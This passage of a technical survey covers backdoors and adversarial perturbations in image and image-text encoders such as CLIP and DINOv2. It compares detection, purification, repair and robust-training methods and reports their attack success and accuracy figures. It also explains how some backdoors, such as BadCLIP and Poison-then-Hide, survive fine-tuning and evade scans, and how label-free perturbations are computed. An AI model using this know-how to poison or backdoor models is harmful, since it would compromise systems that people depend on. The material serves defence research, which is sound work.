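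$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E] \ \geq\ H(S) - H(S \mid R) = I(S;R)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about the suspect's embedding from the reference embeddings. If it is zero, the bound guarantees no gap. The guaranteed gap grows as the encoders agree more on clean pictures.

The bound applies to averages, and to embeddings that come from another picture chosen at random. An attacker could instead choose a target close to the original. A trigger that makes a wolf look like a husky would cause much less disagreement than one that makes a lorry look like a dog, so the bound doesn't directly apply to real backdoors.

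### Detection and purification results

A second version of the network corrects embeddings instead of scoring them, which Chen and colleagues call purification. They add noise to clean embeddings from the suspect encoder and train the network to remove it, using the reference embeddings as a guide. When the encoder is in use, the network adjusts suspicious embeddings to fit the references.

The main tests used two references, DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP 2. These are the average results, where the accuracy on attacked pictures is the share that the classifier assigns to their true class:

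| | Image-only backdoors | Image-text backdoors | Adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Detection AUC | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Attack success, undefended | 99.2% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Attack success, purified | 3.4% | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy on attacked pictures, undefended | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy on attacked pictures, purified | 66.5% | 54.8% | 63.7% |
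| Clean accuracy, purified | 77.5% | 64.0% | 78.6% |

Purification restored the correct class for most triggered pictures and didn't reduce clean accuracy on the image-only encoders. Noisy Alignment, the most resistant of the seven image-only backdoors, succeeded about 18% of the time after purification.

Adversarial perturbations are harder to detect, probably because they can push a picture into a neighbouring class with only a small shift. For one of the five attacks, detection was close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.53, but purification still restored the correct class for 75% of the pictures. A defender who is able to purify every input may therefore do better than one who purifies only the inputs the detector flags.

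Other detectors were better in particular settings. Decomp had an AUC of 0.99 on the image-only backdoors but only 0.72 on the image-text ones. The density score appears to have had a perfect AUC on the image-text backdoors but 0.31 on the image-only ones, where triggered pictures scored as less suspicious than clean ones. A user who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would struggle to choose between them.

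A team that trusts DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 enough to purify a suspect encoder with them could often use one of them instead. Keeping the suspect encoder makes more sense if a large index or many classifiers already depend on its embeddings, or if it was trained for a specialized field. In a specialized field, however, general-purpose reference encoders may not capture the distinctions that matter, and the main tests of purification used ordinary ImageNet pictures.

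### When the reference can't be trusted

DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense both assume that the reference encoder is clean. Chen and colleagues tested what happens to purification when the trigger also affects some of the references. Their four references were DINOv2, SigLIP 2, and two models trained in other ways, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec.

| References affected | Accuracy on triggered pictures | Attack success |
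|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
| DINOv2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The defence can fail even when most of its references are clean. The attack succeeded about a quarter of the time when SigLIP 2 was the only reference affected, but only 3.9% of the time when the other three were affected and SigLIP 2 was clean. The network had evidently learned to depend mostly on SigLIP 2, so adding more references doesn't necessarily make the defence safer. A team can test for this in its own setup by changing the picture given to one reference at a time and measuring how far the purified embedding moves.

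The reference encoders should come directly from their original publishers, and each file's hash should be checked against the published one, because someone may have altered a republished copy of an encoder such as DINOv2.

Independent training is harder to verify. Two organisations can train on overlapping collections of web pictures, and a backdoor planted in the shared part could affect both encoders. Both would then place a triggered picture similarly, so comparing them would not reveal the backdoor. The repeated birthday-cake pictures in Conceptual Captions suggest that this can happen, since a similar weakness appeared in two models trained on different but related datasets. Reference encoders trained on different kinds of data are therefore safer than several trained on data from the same web crawl.

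### What to conclude from a clean result

The value of a clean scan depends on which attacks the scan can detect. Suppose one in a hundred encoders on a download site has a backdoor, and a scan catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of clean encoders. A clean result then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.05%. But if half of the attackers use an attack like DRUPE that the scan always misses, the chance falls only to about 0.55%. The scan is still worth running, because copying an old published attack takes less skill than designing one that evades detection.

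If the checks that examine inputs raise no alarm for a month, that may just mean nobody has submitted the trigger, since an attacker can wait to use it. These checks are therefore more useful as permanent monitoring than as a test before adoption. The team should keep the flagged pictures, because several with the same odd pattern are much stronger evidence than one.

A clean result also applies only to the weights that the team checked. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) builds a backdoor that stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. On a ResNet-50 encoder, the trigger worked 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning on aerial photographs and 87% of the time afterwards. DECREE flagged none of the five encoders before or after fine-tuning. DeDe performed close to chance at telling triggered pictures from clean ones.

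That ResNet-50 was originally trained with labels, but the attack also affected CLIP and DINOv2. In a test where the attacker and the user had different sets of aerial photographs, the trigger switched pictures from other classes to the target 49% of the time with CLIP and 40% with DINOv2. CLIP-Inspector, a newer detector made for CLIP, flagged all five backdoored CLIP models it was tested on. There is no comparable result for DINOv2. Jin and colleagues didn't test DEFUSE or the Platonic Defense.

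The attacker does have to guess roughly what task the user will fine-tune the encoder for. When Jin and colleagues prepared a backdoor for photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the trigger changed the classification of only 0.04% of the pictures. A hospital that adapts a public encoder to a common task, such as finding pneumonia in chest X-rays, is easier to anticipate than a factory that sorts its own unusual parts. Either way, the team should repeat its checks on the fine-tuned encoder, since that is the version it will use.

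## Removing a backdoor from a trained encoder

If an inspection finds a backdoor, the simplest response is to switch to another encoder. That isn't always possible, for example if a hospital trained its own on scans that nobody else has. The hospital can then try to remove the backdoor by training the encoder a little further on clean data, which often takes only a few hours on one GPU. But clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so ordinary training may hardly change how the encoder responds to it.

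### CleanCLIP

In *CleanCLIP* (2023), Bansal, Singhi and colleagues trained a CLIP model on Conceptual Captions with 1,500 poisoned pairs whose false captions were about bananas. They then fine-tuned it for ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs with CLIP's usual loss. The backdoor's success rate fell only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

CleanCLIP adds a second loss that compares images only with images and captions only with captions. An image and an augmented copy of it form a positive pair, as do a caption and a slightly reworded copy. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of image i and its caption, and a tilde marks the altered copies, the total loss is

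$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_i \left[\log \frac{e^{x_i\cdot \tilde{x}_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{x_i\cdot \tilde{x}_k/\tau}} + \log \frac{e^{y_i\cdot \tilde{y}_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{y_i\cdot \tilde{y}_k/\tau}}\right]$$

The number λ sets the weight of the second loss and was 1 in the main tests.

The backdoor is a link between a pattern in images and a word in captions. The image part of the second loss involves no captions, so placing an image near "banana" does not lower it. The encoder lowers it by representing what distinguishes one picture from the rest of the batch, which is mostly the picture's content. As the embedding comes to depend more on content, a trigger changes it less.

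The embeddings fit this explanation. Bansal and colleagues compared the embeddings of photographs with those of copies that had a faint second picture laid over them as a trigger. In the poisoned model, a photograph and its triggered copy had an average cosine similarity of 0.19. After CleanCLIP, the similarity was about 0.72, close to the 0.8 of a model that had never been poisoned.

These are the results with each loss alone and with both:

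| Fine-tuning loss | Patch, attack success | Patch, clean accuracy | Overlay, attack success | Overlay, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.9% | 19.1% | 99.5% | 18.3% |
| Image-text only | 99.8% | 18.5% | 99.0% | 17.8% |
| Within images and within texts only | 0.9% | 13.1% | 0.5% | 11.1% |
| Both | 10.5% | 18.1% | 9.8% | 18.1% |

Used alone, the second loss removes almost all of the backdoor, but images and captions become misaligned and zero-shot accuracy drops by six or seven percentage points. Adding the image-text loss prevents most of that misalignment but leaves some of the backdoor in place.

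The data has to be clean for this to work. When Bansal and colleagues used both losses during the original training, with the poisoned pairs still in the data, the patch succeeded 91% of the time. The amount of clean data also matters. After a repair with 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still worked 53% of the time, compared with 6% for the overlay, which is harder for a person to notice.

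Another test used a stronger model, OpenAI's released CLIP, with a backdoor planted in it. Fine-tuning on 250,000 clean image-text pairs cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17% and lowered the model's accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

A team that only needs a classifier can fine-tune the image encoder on labelled images instead. Fine-tuning on 50,000 of these cut the attack success rate to 0.2% or less for all four backdoors tested. However, this training does nothing to keep images matched to their captions.

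### BadCLIP

CleanCLIP was tested on attacks that weren't designed to withstand it. In *BadCLIP* (2024), Liang, Zhu and colleagues designed a backdoor to survive fine-tuning by keeping the embeddings of triggered pictures close to the natural embeddings of the target class. This backdoor needs only a small change to the encoder. It is also consistent with clean pictures and captions of the target class, so fine-tuning on them corrects little.

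After a repair with 100,000 clean pairs, the backdoor was almost intact:

| | Ordinary patch | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| Image-text fine-tuning | 64.5% | 92.5% |
| CleanCLIP | 17.1% | 89.6% |

Repairing the encoder with clean pairs from a different dataset, SBU Captions, hardly helped. BadCLIP still succeeded 87.2% of the time, and accuracy fell from 58.6% to 49.5%. The backdoor also carried over to a linear probe, where it succeeded 99.1% of the time before CleanCLIP and 66.4% afterwards. The five other working backdoors that Liang and colleagues tried succeeded less than 0.2% of the time on the probe, even without a repair.

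The backdoor's survival is well established, because other teams have since measured it too, but the explanation is less certain. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that BadCLIP's triggered pictures formed their own cluster and were almost never nearest to real pictures of the target class. But they were close to the target's caption, which is enough to mislead a zero-shot classifier.

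Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) describe a successor, *BadCLIP++*, that is harder still to remove. After poisoning 0.3% of the data, they report attack success above 99.9% under 19 defences, ranging from data filters to fine-tuning repairs, with accuracy down by less than 0.8%.

### Finer changes to the captions

CleanCLIP rewords captions but seldom changes their meaning. In *CleanerCLIP*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue that this is why CleanCLIP fails against BadCLIP, and they add caption changes that do alter the meaning.

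The program might turn the caption "a small dog chases a red ball" into a short true version, "dog chases ball", and a false one, "a small dog carries a red ball". The false version replaces the adjectives, the verb or the nouns, because the defender doesn't know which the attacker used. Training moves the picture's representation towards that of the true version and away from that of the false one. The program does this for only 1,000 captions per pass, or 3,000 against BadCLIP, and the rest of the 500,000 clean pairs go through ordinary CleanCLIP.

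In one set of tests, CleanCLIP lowered the BadCLIP attack's success rate from 99.3% to 69.9%, and CleanerCLIP lowered it to 17.9%. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 52.6% with CleanCLIP and to 51.3% with CleanerCLIP, so the extra protection reduced accuracy by only another 1.3 points. CleanerCLIP's advantage depended on the attack, and it was only half a point better against a faint overlay.

The poisoned and clean pairs came from the same 500,000-pair subset of Conceptual Captions, a closer match than most teams could arrange. The benefit also depends on the encoder. When Sun and colleagues repeated the test with a transformer, ViT-B/32, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 64.6% of the time after the CleanerCLIP defense. Xun and colleagues didn't test triggers hidden in text.

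### Repair guided by image segmentation

Choosing the clean data according to what the backdoor affects can also improve the repair. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) identifies what is affected using a segmentation model, which outlines the objects in a picture.

Suppose a poisoned CLIP model lists an umbrella among the objects in a photograph of a dog. The program uses the segmentation model to look for the umbrella, then runs CLIP again on each region that the segmentation model outlines. If the segmentation model doesn't find the umbrella and CLIP doesn't list it for any of the regions, the program treats it as a sign of a trigger. The program also records which labels occur alongside the suspected trigger, and the clean fine-tuning set then includes more pictures with those labels. The fine-tuning follows CleanCLIP's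 settings.

The program detected 87% to 90% of triggers in four tests with 500 or 1,000 poisoned pictures. That figure measures only the search, not how much of the backdoor a repair removes. The search also needs pictures that carry the trigger, which someone who has only downloaded an encoder may not have. The method doesn't obviously save data either, since Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned on 100,000 pairs for a model trained on 3 million and 250,000 for one trained on 400 million, the same amounts that Bansal and colleagues used.

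### InverTune

InverTune needs no triggered pictures because it reconstructs a working trigger from the model. It starts by computing a single pattern that makes the model misclassify as many pictures as possible. The class that gains the most pictures varies from run to run in a clean model, but in a backdoored one the pattern tends to exploit the backdoor, so the errors concentrate in the attacker's class. In a BadCLIP model whose target was "mushroom", the pattern raised the number of pictures classified as mushrooms from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000.

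Once it has a target class, the program searches for a trigger that moves pictures towards that class while changing them as little as possible. It then compares the network's activations with and without the trigger and picks out the neurons that differ most. Only those neurons change during the final fine-tuning, which trains them to respond to a triggered picture as they do to a clean one. A second term in the loss keeps the similarities between clean images and captions close to their original values.

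Sun and colleagues compared this with earlier repairs on a ResNet-50 CLIP model containing BadCLIP. PAR is another repair by fine-tuning.

| Repair | Clean data | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.4% | 58.3% |
| Image-text fine-tuning | 500,000 pairs | 86.0% | 54.2% |
| CleanCLIP | 500,000 pairs | 75.2% | 54.2% |
| CleanerCLIP | 500,000 pairs | 21.2% | 51.7% |
| PAR | 500,000 pairs | 17.8% | 51.0% |
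| InverTune | 50,000 images | 0.5% | 55.3% |

The whole process took about two hours on one consumer GPU. On a clean model it lowered accuracy by less than one point, so a team that only suspects a backdoor loses little by running it. A model with four backdoors needed two rounds, after which each trigger worked at most 2.3% of the time.

The repair can fail if the program identifies the wrong target. Sun and colleagues tested this by deliberately giving it wrong targets. With "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the repair still cut the attack's success rate to 1%, but the rate stayed at 49% with "maillot", a swimsuit, and at 79% with "bee". The program also looks for the target in a fixed list, here the thousand ImageNet classes, so it could miss a target unlike anything on the list.

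*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a similar repair for CLIP models adapted to a task by training their text prompts. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled pictures that carry the recovered trigger cuts the attack's success rate below 10%. The repair needs a small labelled dataset from the same task.

### Repair without naming a target

InverTune searches for the target class with a small patch, which suits some triggers better than others. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, tested it on the BadVision backdoor, whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. The target was again "mushroom", but InverTune identified "maraca", and the backdoor still worked 55.7% of the time after the repair. In another test, they replaced BadCLIP's patch with an image-wide pattern. InverTune again identified the wrong class, and the backdoor still worked 72.6% of the time. When they supplied the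 correct class, that rate fell to 3.5%.

GARD, their own method, doesn't look for a target at all. For each clean picture, it computes a change δ that moves the embedding as far as possible, then trains the encoder to undo the movement:

$$\min_f \ \max_{\delta}\ \big[\,1 - \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)\big]$$

The clean picture's embedding, f(x), stays fixed in this comparison, so the altered picture's embedding has to move back to it. GARD uses two kinds of change, a faint one over the whole picture and a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. Neither has to match the real trigger, because a backdoored encoder is unusually sensitive to many changes of the same general kind as the trigger. Training also uses CLIP's usual loss on clean pictures to keep them matched with their captions.

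The method needs both the patch and the faint change. Without the patch, BadCLIP's success rate stayed at 99.8%, and without the faint change, BadVision's stayed at 36.6%. With both, the success rate fell below 1% for all six backdoors on both encoders tested. It also stayed below 1% when attackers knew the method and trained their backdoors to resist it.

The main tests used 20,000 labelled ImageNet pictures and took 43 minutes. With less data, the image-wide trigger was much harder to remove:

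| Clean pictures | BadCLIP (patch) | BadVision (image-wide) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.6% | 87.6% |
| 5,000 | 3.8% | 61.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.1% | 15.9% |
| 20,000 | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Accuracy on ImageNet changed by less than three points with ViT-B/32 but fell by as much as six with ResNet-50. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because the model had just been trained on ImageNet images with their class names. When Wang and colleagues trained on captioned web images instead and measured how well the model matched images with captions, accuracy fell by two to eight points.

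A few poisoned pictures in the clean set can undo the repair. Wang and colleagues added pictures with BadCLIP's trigger and the attacker's label to the 20,000 clean ones. After repair, the attack still succeeded 19% of the time with one such picture, 69% with two and 99% with twenty. A repair set therefore can't come from the data that poisoned the encoder, because at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, a random 20,000 pictures would include about 60 poisoned ones.

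### Distilling into a fresh encoder

A team can use distillation instead of correcting the suspect encoder's weights. They train a new encoder to reproduce the old one's embeddings on clean pictures. These pictures don't contain the trigger, so the new encoder gets no examples of how the old one responds to it. The team doesn't need labels, captions or a guess at the trigger.

In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, distillation cut the attack's success rate below 1%, but it also lowered accuracy markedly, and accuracy fell further as the clean set shrank. This is expected because the new encoder learns only from the clean set, while the old one learned from its whole training set. Distillation therefore suits a team with plenty of trustworthy unlabelled pictures, such as a company with its own photo archive.

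MIMIC, a method that Jin and colleagues list among existing defences, also distils from a clean reference encoder.

### When to repair, retrain or discard

Discarding the encoder is better than repairing it if a trusted one performs about as well on the team's own task. The stronger poisoned models in these tests were altered copies of OpenAI's CLIP. The original ResNet-50 model scores 59.6% on ImageNet, higher than any of its repaired copies above. A large search index is a weak reason to prefer repair, because fine-tuning changes the embeddings and the team may have to embed the collection again anyway.

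**Repair** makes sense if no good replacement exists and the team has at least 20,000 clean pictures from a source the attacker couldn't reach. With fewer than 10,000, the results above give little reason to trust a repair against an image-wide trigger. It is reasonable to accept a repaired encoder if the attack success rate is below 1% for every trigger tested and accuracy on the team's own task drops by no more than three points. The best published repairs often meet this standard, but the right limit depends on the use. A moderation filter may need a stricter one, since at 1% someone who submits a thousand triggered pictures would still get about ten past it.

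The team should **retrain** the encoder if two rounds of repair miss that standard and it has the original training data. It should filter the data first and use a protective method such as SafeCLIP, or the new encoder could learn the same backdoor. Retraining is also the better choice after targeted poisoning, because these repairs target triggers, and targeted poisoning makes the encoder misread a single photograph without one. Retraining takes about 100 GPU-hours on Conceptual Captions and far more on hundreds of millions of pairs. If the team lacks the compute or the data, it should distil or discard the encoder.

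To measure attack success, the team needs a trigger, which can come from a search or from pictures that its monitoring flagged. The team can also plant two harmless backdoors in a private copy of the encoder, one with a patch and one with an image-wide pattern, and check that the repair removes both. If the repair fails this test, the team has good reason to stop, but a repair that passes may still leave an unknown backdoor in place. The test is worth the effort because published results vary. After repair with CleanCLIP, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 75% of the time in Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50 test and 20% of the time in Wang and colleagues'.

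After a repair, the team should rerun these tests:

- Attack success in every use of the encoder, including linear probes and search. After CleanerCLIP, BadCLIP's target came first for 18% of triggered pictures but was among the top ten for 28%.
- Clean accuracy on the team's own task, broken down by class, since an average can hide damage to rare subjects.
- The checks for hidden backdoors that it ran before the repair, using the new weights.
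- All of the above again after any later fine-tuning, since training on clean data, which most of these repairs also involve, can activate a dormant backdoor.

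## Sensitivity of image-only encoders to small input changes

Slightly altering a picture can make an encoder produce a misleading embedding, even if the encoder has no backdoor. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* on DINOv2, which learns without captions or negatives. A linear classifier on DINOv2's embeddings classified 98% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 4% when the researchers changed each colour value by at most 8 on the 255-step scale (written 8/255). Their attack used neither the classifier nor any labels.

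### Computing a perturbation without labels

An attack on an ordinary classifier looks for the change that most increases the loss for the correct label. Without labels, the attacker can move the picture's embedding as far as possible from where it was. For a picture x and an encoder f, the goal is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\| \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every colour value } i$$

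The gradient of this distance shows whether raising or lowering each colour value moves the embedding further. Changing one value has a tiny effect, but a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and an attacker can make their effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. If all values had equally strong effects on some output, the attacker's change would move that output almost 400 times as far as typical noise of the same size. This helps explain why, as *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports, DINOv2 copes well with blur, compression and the loss of colour but collapses under a standard attack.

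Three attacks appear in most of the results below:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step that changes every value by the full amount allowed.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and brings the picture back within the limit after each one.
- AutoAttack combines four attacks on a classifier: two self-adjusting versions of PGD, a search for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, and a random search that needs only the classifier's outputs.

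FGSM and PGD can target either a classifier's loss or the embedding. Kowalczuk and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD on the embedding. They started from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the embedding distance is zero at the clean image and its gradient there gives no useful direction.

Some attackers compute a single pattern that works on many pictures. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) points to attacks of this general kind that work without knowledge of the encoder's training data or the user's task, even after the user has fine-tuned the encoder. Anyone who builds on a popular public encoder should therefore assume that attackers can prepare in advance.

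### Do false negatives make an encoder fragile?

Gupta and colleagues argued in 2022 that contrastive training makes encoders more sensitive to small input changes than training with labels does. False negatives make uniformity apply to individual pictures instead of classes, so each class spreads out and the margins between classes shrink. A picture near the edge of its class then needs only a small change to cross into a neighboring class.

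They tested this by training ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with closely matched settings. With SimCLR, two pictures from different classes were on average 1.19 times as far apart as two from the same class. With SupCon, which uses labels, the ratio was 1.98. Accuracy under attack followed the same order:

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with labels | 95.4% | 29.6% | 18.6% |
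| SupCon | 95.5% | 38.8% | 24.3% |
| SimCLR | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.7% |

The step from small margins to fragility is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a picture's embedding is a distance m from the nearest class boundary, and a change of one unit in the input moves the embedding by at most L. An attacker needs an input change of at least m/L to cross that boundary. Gupta and colleagues' argument is about m, but fragility also depends on L, which varies with the encoder's design and training. An encoder with wide margins can still be fragile if small input changes move its embeddings far.

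If false negatives cause SimCLR's disadvantage, it should be smaller on CIFAR-100, where only about one negative in a hundred is false, than on CIFAR-10, where about one in ten is. The gap between SimCLR and SupCon did shrink. Under AutoAttack, SimCLR lost 85% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SupCon lost 75%, while on CIFAR-100 they lost 87% and 84%. But SimCLR's disadvantage compared with ordinary training with labels was about as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

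Gupta and colleagues tested this more directly by no longer using very similar images as negative pairs, since these were probably false negatives. Similarities are unreliable early in training, so they started with a cosine threshold of 0.99 and gradually lowered it to 0.7. This raised SimCLR's accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing a little over half of the gap with SupCon, and slightly raised clean accuracy.

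This is good evidence that false negatives contribute to the problem, and removing them adds little computation to training. But removing them is far from an adequate defence, since accuracy at 2/255 rose only from 4.3% to 8.7%.

### Public encoders don't follow the pattern

Gupta and colleagues also tested public encoders trained on ImageNet, using AutoAttack with changes limited to 0.25/255. SimCLR kept an accuracy of 4.4%, compared with 17.3% for BYOL and 16.2% for a supervised network. Among transformers, the contrastive method MoCo v3 kept 27.9%, DINO 51.5% and a supervised transformer 47.0%. BYOL and DINO don't use negatives, so these results fit the claim. Under PGD at 1/255, however, DINO kept only 14.1%, compared with 27.5% for the supervised transformer.

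SwAV is harder to explain because it sorts images into clusters and has no negatives, yet it scored 11.7% under PGD, barely better than SimCLR's 10.9%. Gupta and colleagues point out that SwAV spreads images equally over its clusters, which also produces uniformity. If this explains the result, uniformity is the underlying problem and false negatives are only one source of it.

A later comparison contradicts the claim more directly. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised methods on ResNet-50. MoCo v3, which has negatives, was the most robust overall, and DINO was among the weakest. The table combines their results for ResNet-50 with Gupta and colleagues' results for transformers, using FGSM at 0.25/255 in both cases:

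| Method | Negatives | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with labels | – | 38.8% | 61.4% |
| SimCLR | Yes | 24.3% | – |
| MoCo v3 | Yes | 42.7% | 46.7% |
| BYOL | No | 39.4% | – |
| SwAV | No | 24.7% | – |
| DINO | No | 24.7% | 58.4% |

The two teams' measurements are consistent. For SimCLR and BYOL on ResNet-50, their FGSM results agree to within a tenth of a point. They reached different conclusions because Gupta and colleagues tested MoCo v3 and DINO only as transformers. On ResNet-50, MoCo v3 beats the supervised network and DINO is far behind it. On a transformer, MoCo v3 is well behind the supervised network and DINO is almost level with it. We therefore can't predict how robust a particular encoder will be from whether its method uses negatives.

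Çağatan and colleagues also compared three versions of MoCo, all of which use InfoNCE. Averaged over all their attacks, the first version lost 71% of its accuracy, the second 52% and the third 46%. They attribute the smaller losses to the small networks that later versions add after the encoder during training, but the versions also differ in augmentations and batch size. The distances they measured within and between classes on CIFAR-10 didn't explain which encoders were more robust.

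Those averages make the encoders look safer than they are, because they include attacks as weak as changing a single pixel. Under 40 steps of PGD at 1/255, every method, including training with labels, fell to 1.2% or less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a wider comparison, reports average attack success rates of about 28% for both self-supervised and image-text encoders and 34% for supervised ones, with a large overlap between the groups.

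Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence against contrastive training. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, trained their own networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and also found that contrastive learning without labels was the least robust. False negatives probably do some harm, but network design and other training details can matter more. For someone choosing between public encoders, the differences matter little unless they persist at realistic perturbation sizes. An ordinary image file can't store a change of 0.25/255, because it rounds colours to whole steps of 1/255.

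### Making the perturbed view a positive

Contrastive adversarial training needs no labels because it can use the perturbed picture as one of the two views. With t and t′ for two random augmentations and ℓ for the contrastive loss, the basic form is

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_x\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(t(x)+\delta,\ t'(x)\big)$$

In each training step, the program searches for the change δ that makes the current encoder worst at matching the two views, then adjusts the encoder to match them despite that change. Over time, small changes move the embeddings less, which lowers the L in the earlier argument. The search makes each step take several times as much computation.

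*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) introduced RoCL, which adds an adversarially perturbed view of each image as an extra positive alongside the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier on RoCL's embeddings kept 40.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 0.6% for SimCLR and 44.5% for a network trained adversarially with labels. RoCL's accuracy on clean images was 83.7%, and SimCLR's was 91.3%.

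Robustness depends on how the training perturbations are computed. When Kim and colleagues computed them only to lower the cosine similarity between the two views, accuracy under PGD was 9.3%. It was 40.3% when they used the full contrastive loss, which also draws the perturbed view towards other images.

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents ACL, which trains on two pairs of views for each picture, one clean and one with both views perturbed. Clean and perturbed views produce different patterns of activity in the network, so ACL keeps separate settings for them in the layers that rescale this activity (batch normalisation) and shares all other weights. ACL is meant to prepare a network for further adversarial training with labels. After that training, accuracy under PGD was 52.8%, compared with 49.4% for a network that started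 from random weights.

*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvCL, which perturbs the whole image instead of its crops because a real attacker will submit whole images. AdvCL also adds a view containing only the image's fine detail. In place of class labels, it clusters the images with another encoder and trains the network to predict each image's cluster under attack. Perturbing whole images produced most of the improvement, raising accuracy under PGD from 43.5% to 50.2%. The fine-detail view added only 0.3 points.

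Fan and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and perturbations of at most 8/255. In linear fine-tuning, they froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on clean images. In full fine-tuning, they trained all the weights on perturbed, labeled images.

| Pretraining | Linear, PGD | Linear, AutoAttack | Full, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with labels | 44.4% | 42.2% | 46.2% |
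| RoCL | 39.5% | 28.4% | 47.9% |
| ACL | 42.9% | 39.1% | 49.3% |
| AdvCL | 50.5% | 42.6% | 49.8% |

With a frozen encoder, AdvCL beats training with labels by six points under PGD but by only 0.4 under AutoAttack, too small a difference to mean much. RoCL loses another 11 points when the attack changes from PGD to AutoAttack. After full fine-tuning, the three methods are within two points of each other, so a team that plans to fine-tune this way gains little from the more complicated ones.

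Removing false negatives helps here too, though less. Gupta and colleagues' method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.8% to 43.1% for RoCL and from 39.8% to 41.3% for ACL. Their starting figure for RoCL is 12 points higher than Fan and colleagues'. Their larger network is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the two results under PGD differ by only four points. The gains are therefore more informative than the absolute figures.

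### Is there still a gap to supervised training?

On small datasets, the gap in robustness has nearly closed, and contrastive pretraining can even produce the more robust model. Ghofrani and colleagues found that full adversarial fine-tuning turned contrastive learning from the least robust method into the most robust. Contrastive pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. With labels for 1% of CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues reached 50.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 37.8% for an earlier kind of self-supervised pretraining.

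Larger networks have been more difficult. A method called DeACL starts from a finished encoder f and trains a robust copy $f_R$ to minimise

$$d\big(f_R(x),\,f(x)\big) + \gamma\, d\big(f_R(x+\delta),\,f_R(x)\big)$$

where d measures how much two embeddings differ in direction. The first term keeps the copy close to the original on clean pictures, and the second keeps perturbed pictures close to clean ones. This is much cheaper than adversarial contrastive training from scratch. Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024), in *ProFeAT*, found that DeACL matched supervised adversarial training on a small network but fell behind on a larger one.

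Addepalli and colleagues think the copy imitates its original too closely, since an encoder trained without attacks has features that a robust one should drop. ProFeAT therefore compares the two encoders only after a projection head, which leaves the copy's embeddings freer to differ. With this and some other changes, they report better results than TRADES, a standard supervised method, on the larger network. The tests still used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In 2025, Çağatan and colleagues wrote that self-supervised adversarial training was still behind supervised training overall.

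Most recent work makes an already trained encoder more robust instead of training a new one. *LORE* (2025) describes label-free adversarial fine-tuning with a setting that controls how much performance on unaltered images the user gives up, and applies it to DINOv2 as well as CLIP. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that DINO and DINOv2 models fine-tuned to resist perturbations of up to 4/255 also agreed better with human judgements of image similarity.

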